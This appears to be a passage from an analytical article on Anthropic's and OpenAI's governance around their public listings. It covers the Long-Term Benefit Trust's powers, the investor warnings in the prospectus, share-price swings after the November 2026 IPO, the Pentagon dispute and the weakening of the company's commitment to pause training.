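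| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic has combined Google's protection with something like OpenAI's. Its founders keep their majority until fewer than three of them have been left in their joint company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

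Anthropic's trust is less powerful than the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions too. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't easily determine what else the trust can do.

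Even the trust's majority on the board can be lost through a vacancy. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

The trustees are distinguished, but none is best known for work on AI safety. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. OpenAI has the advantage here because Kolter and Christiano both study AI safety.

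Fried nevertheless prefers Anthropic's arrangement because investors could dissolve the trust. He expects guardians who can lose their jobs to back down before they do anything extreme. In June 2026, when Gioino interviewed him, a large enough majority of investors was supposed to be able to dissolve it. By the time of the IPO, investors could no longer do so alone. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

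This protects the trust from Wall Street but not from Anthropic's own leaders and staff. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees. Each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so they would have a lot to lose from a costly delay. But any one founder could block such a move by refusing to agree.

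At OpenAI, the equivalent decision belongs to the Foundation's directors, who can give up the Class N stock without asking Altman or the staff. OpenAI also has outside supervisors that Anthropic lacks, because Anthropic was never a charity and has no agreements like OpenAI's with California and Delaware.

### What Anthropic told investors

Altman has promised that OpenAI will warn investors that the mission comes first, and Anthropic has already given a version of that warning. Anthropic asked buyers in its prospectus to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms", and said it would balance profits against "the public good", according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. It also wrote that holders of the public shares will generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

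Balancing is a weaker promise than Altman's. Experts interviewed by ABC News said the filing also gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting humanity. Amodei went further on the day of the listing, saying Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and wouldn't give in to business or political pressure.

Demand was strong despite the warnings. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a PBC. But investors ordered almost seven times as many shares as were on offer, and Anthropic set the price at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and partners bought another $26 billion worth privately. The offering valued the company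 at about $1.5 trillion. In the summer investors had hoped for $2 trillion, but AI shares had fallen heavily since then.

This is somewhat encouraging for OpenAI, since honesty about its mission may cost it little when it lists. But investors may have ignored the warnings because they didn't believe Anthropic would ever give up much money.

### Two weeks of share prices

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and were immediately as volatile as Altman expects OpenAI's to be. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the opening price, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first close, and *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) gives the next two figures. The last figure is based on Forlini's report that the shares were 45% above the offer price.

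| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | 17% higher |
| The following week, lowest point | $73.85 | 11% lower |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 28% higher |
| 4 December | About $120 | 45% higher |

Someone who bought at the opening price and sold at the lowest point lost a third of their money within days. The drop followed a wider fall in technology shares, and news coverage doesn't link it to any decision Anthropic made for its mission. The rise also had causes unrelated to the mission. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reported that Anthropic's upcoming entry into the Nasdaq 100, an index that many funds copy, could lift the price further.

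These two weeks tested whether Anthropic could tolerate a volatile share price, but not whether it would make a safety decision that lowered the price. The swings also suggest that outsiders will struggle to measure how much such a decision affects the price. If OpenAI cancelled a model and its shares fell 10%, the fall would be smaller than some of Anthropic's swings that were unrelated to its mission.

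Anthropic can withstand a low share price much more easily than OpenAI can. It had $131 billion before the IPO and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. With the money from the IPO and the private sale, it should have nearly $250 billion. OpenAI has about half as much and is spending it quickly.

### Has Anthropic loosened its commitments?

The best evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles is its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but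 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive away other customers, and it had not given in when it went public.

That same February, however, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment. Since 2023 its policy had been to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version no longer committed the company to pausing on its own. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

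Critics also object to Anthropic's plans for using AI to build more powerful AI. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies will compete on safety too.

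This defence is reasonable, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies didn't. But it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that most of its plan to slow down depends on the rest of the industry slowing down too. He also found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't automate AI research. Buyers of its shares could fairly conclude that it won't stop for long on its own.

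Nine months before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the trust didn't prevent it. Kaplan explained the decision by citing competitors, and Altman's promise to stand up to shareholders doesn't cover pressure from competitors. In the week of Anthropic's IPO, Altman described the rivalry between AI companies as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad, according to NPR. Even if OpenAI's board ignored the share price completely, the company could still release a model too early because Anthropic was about to release one.
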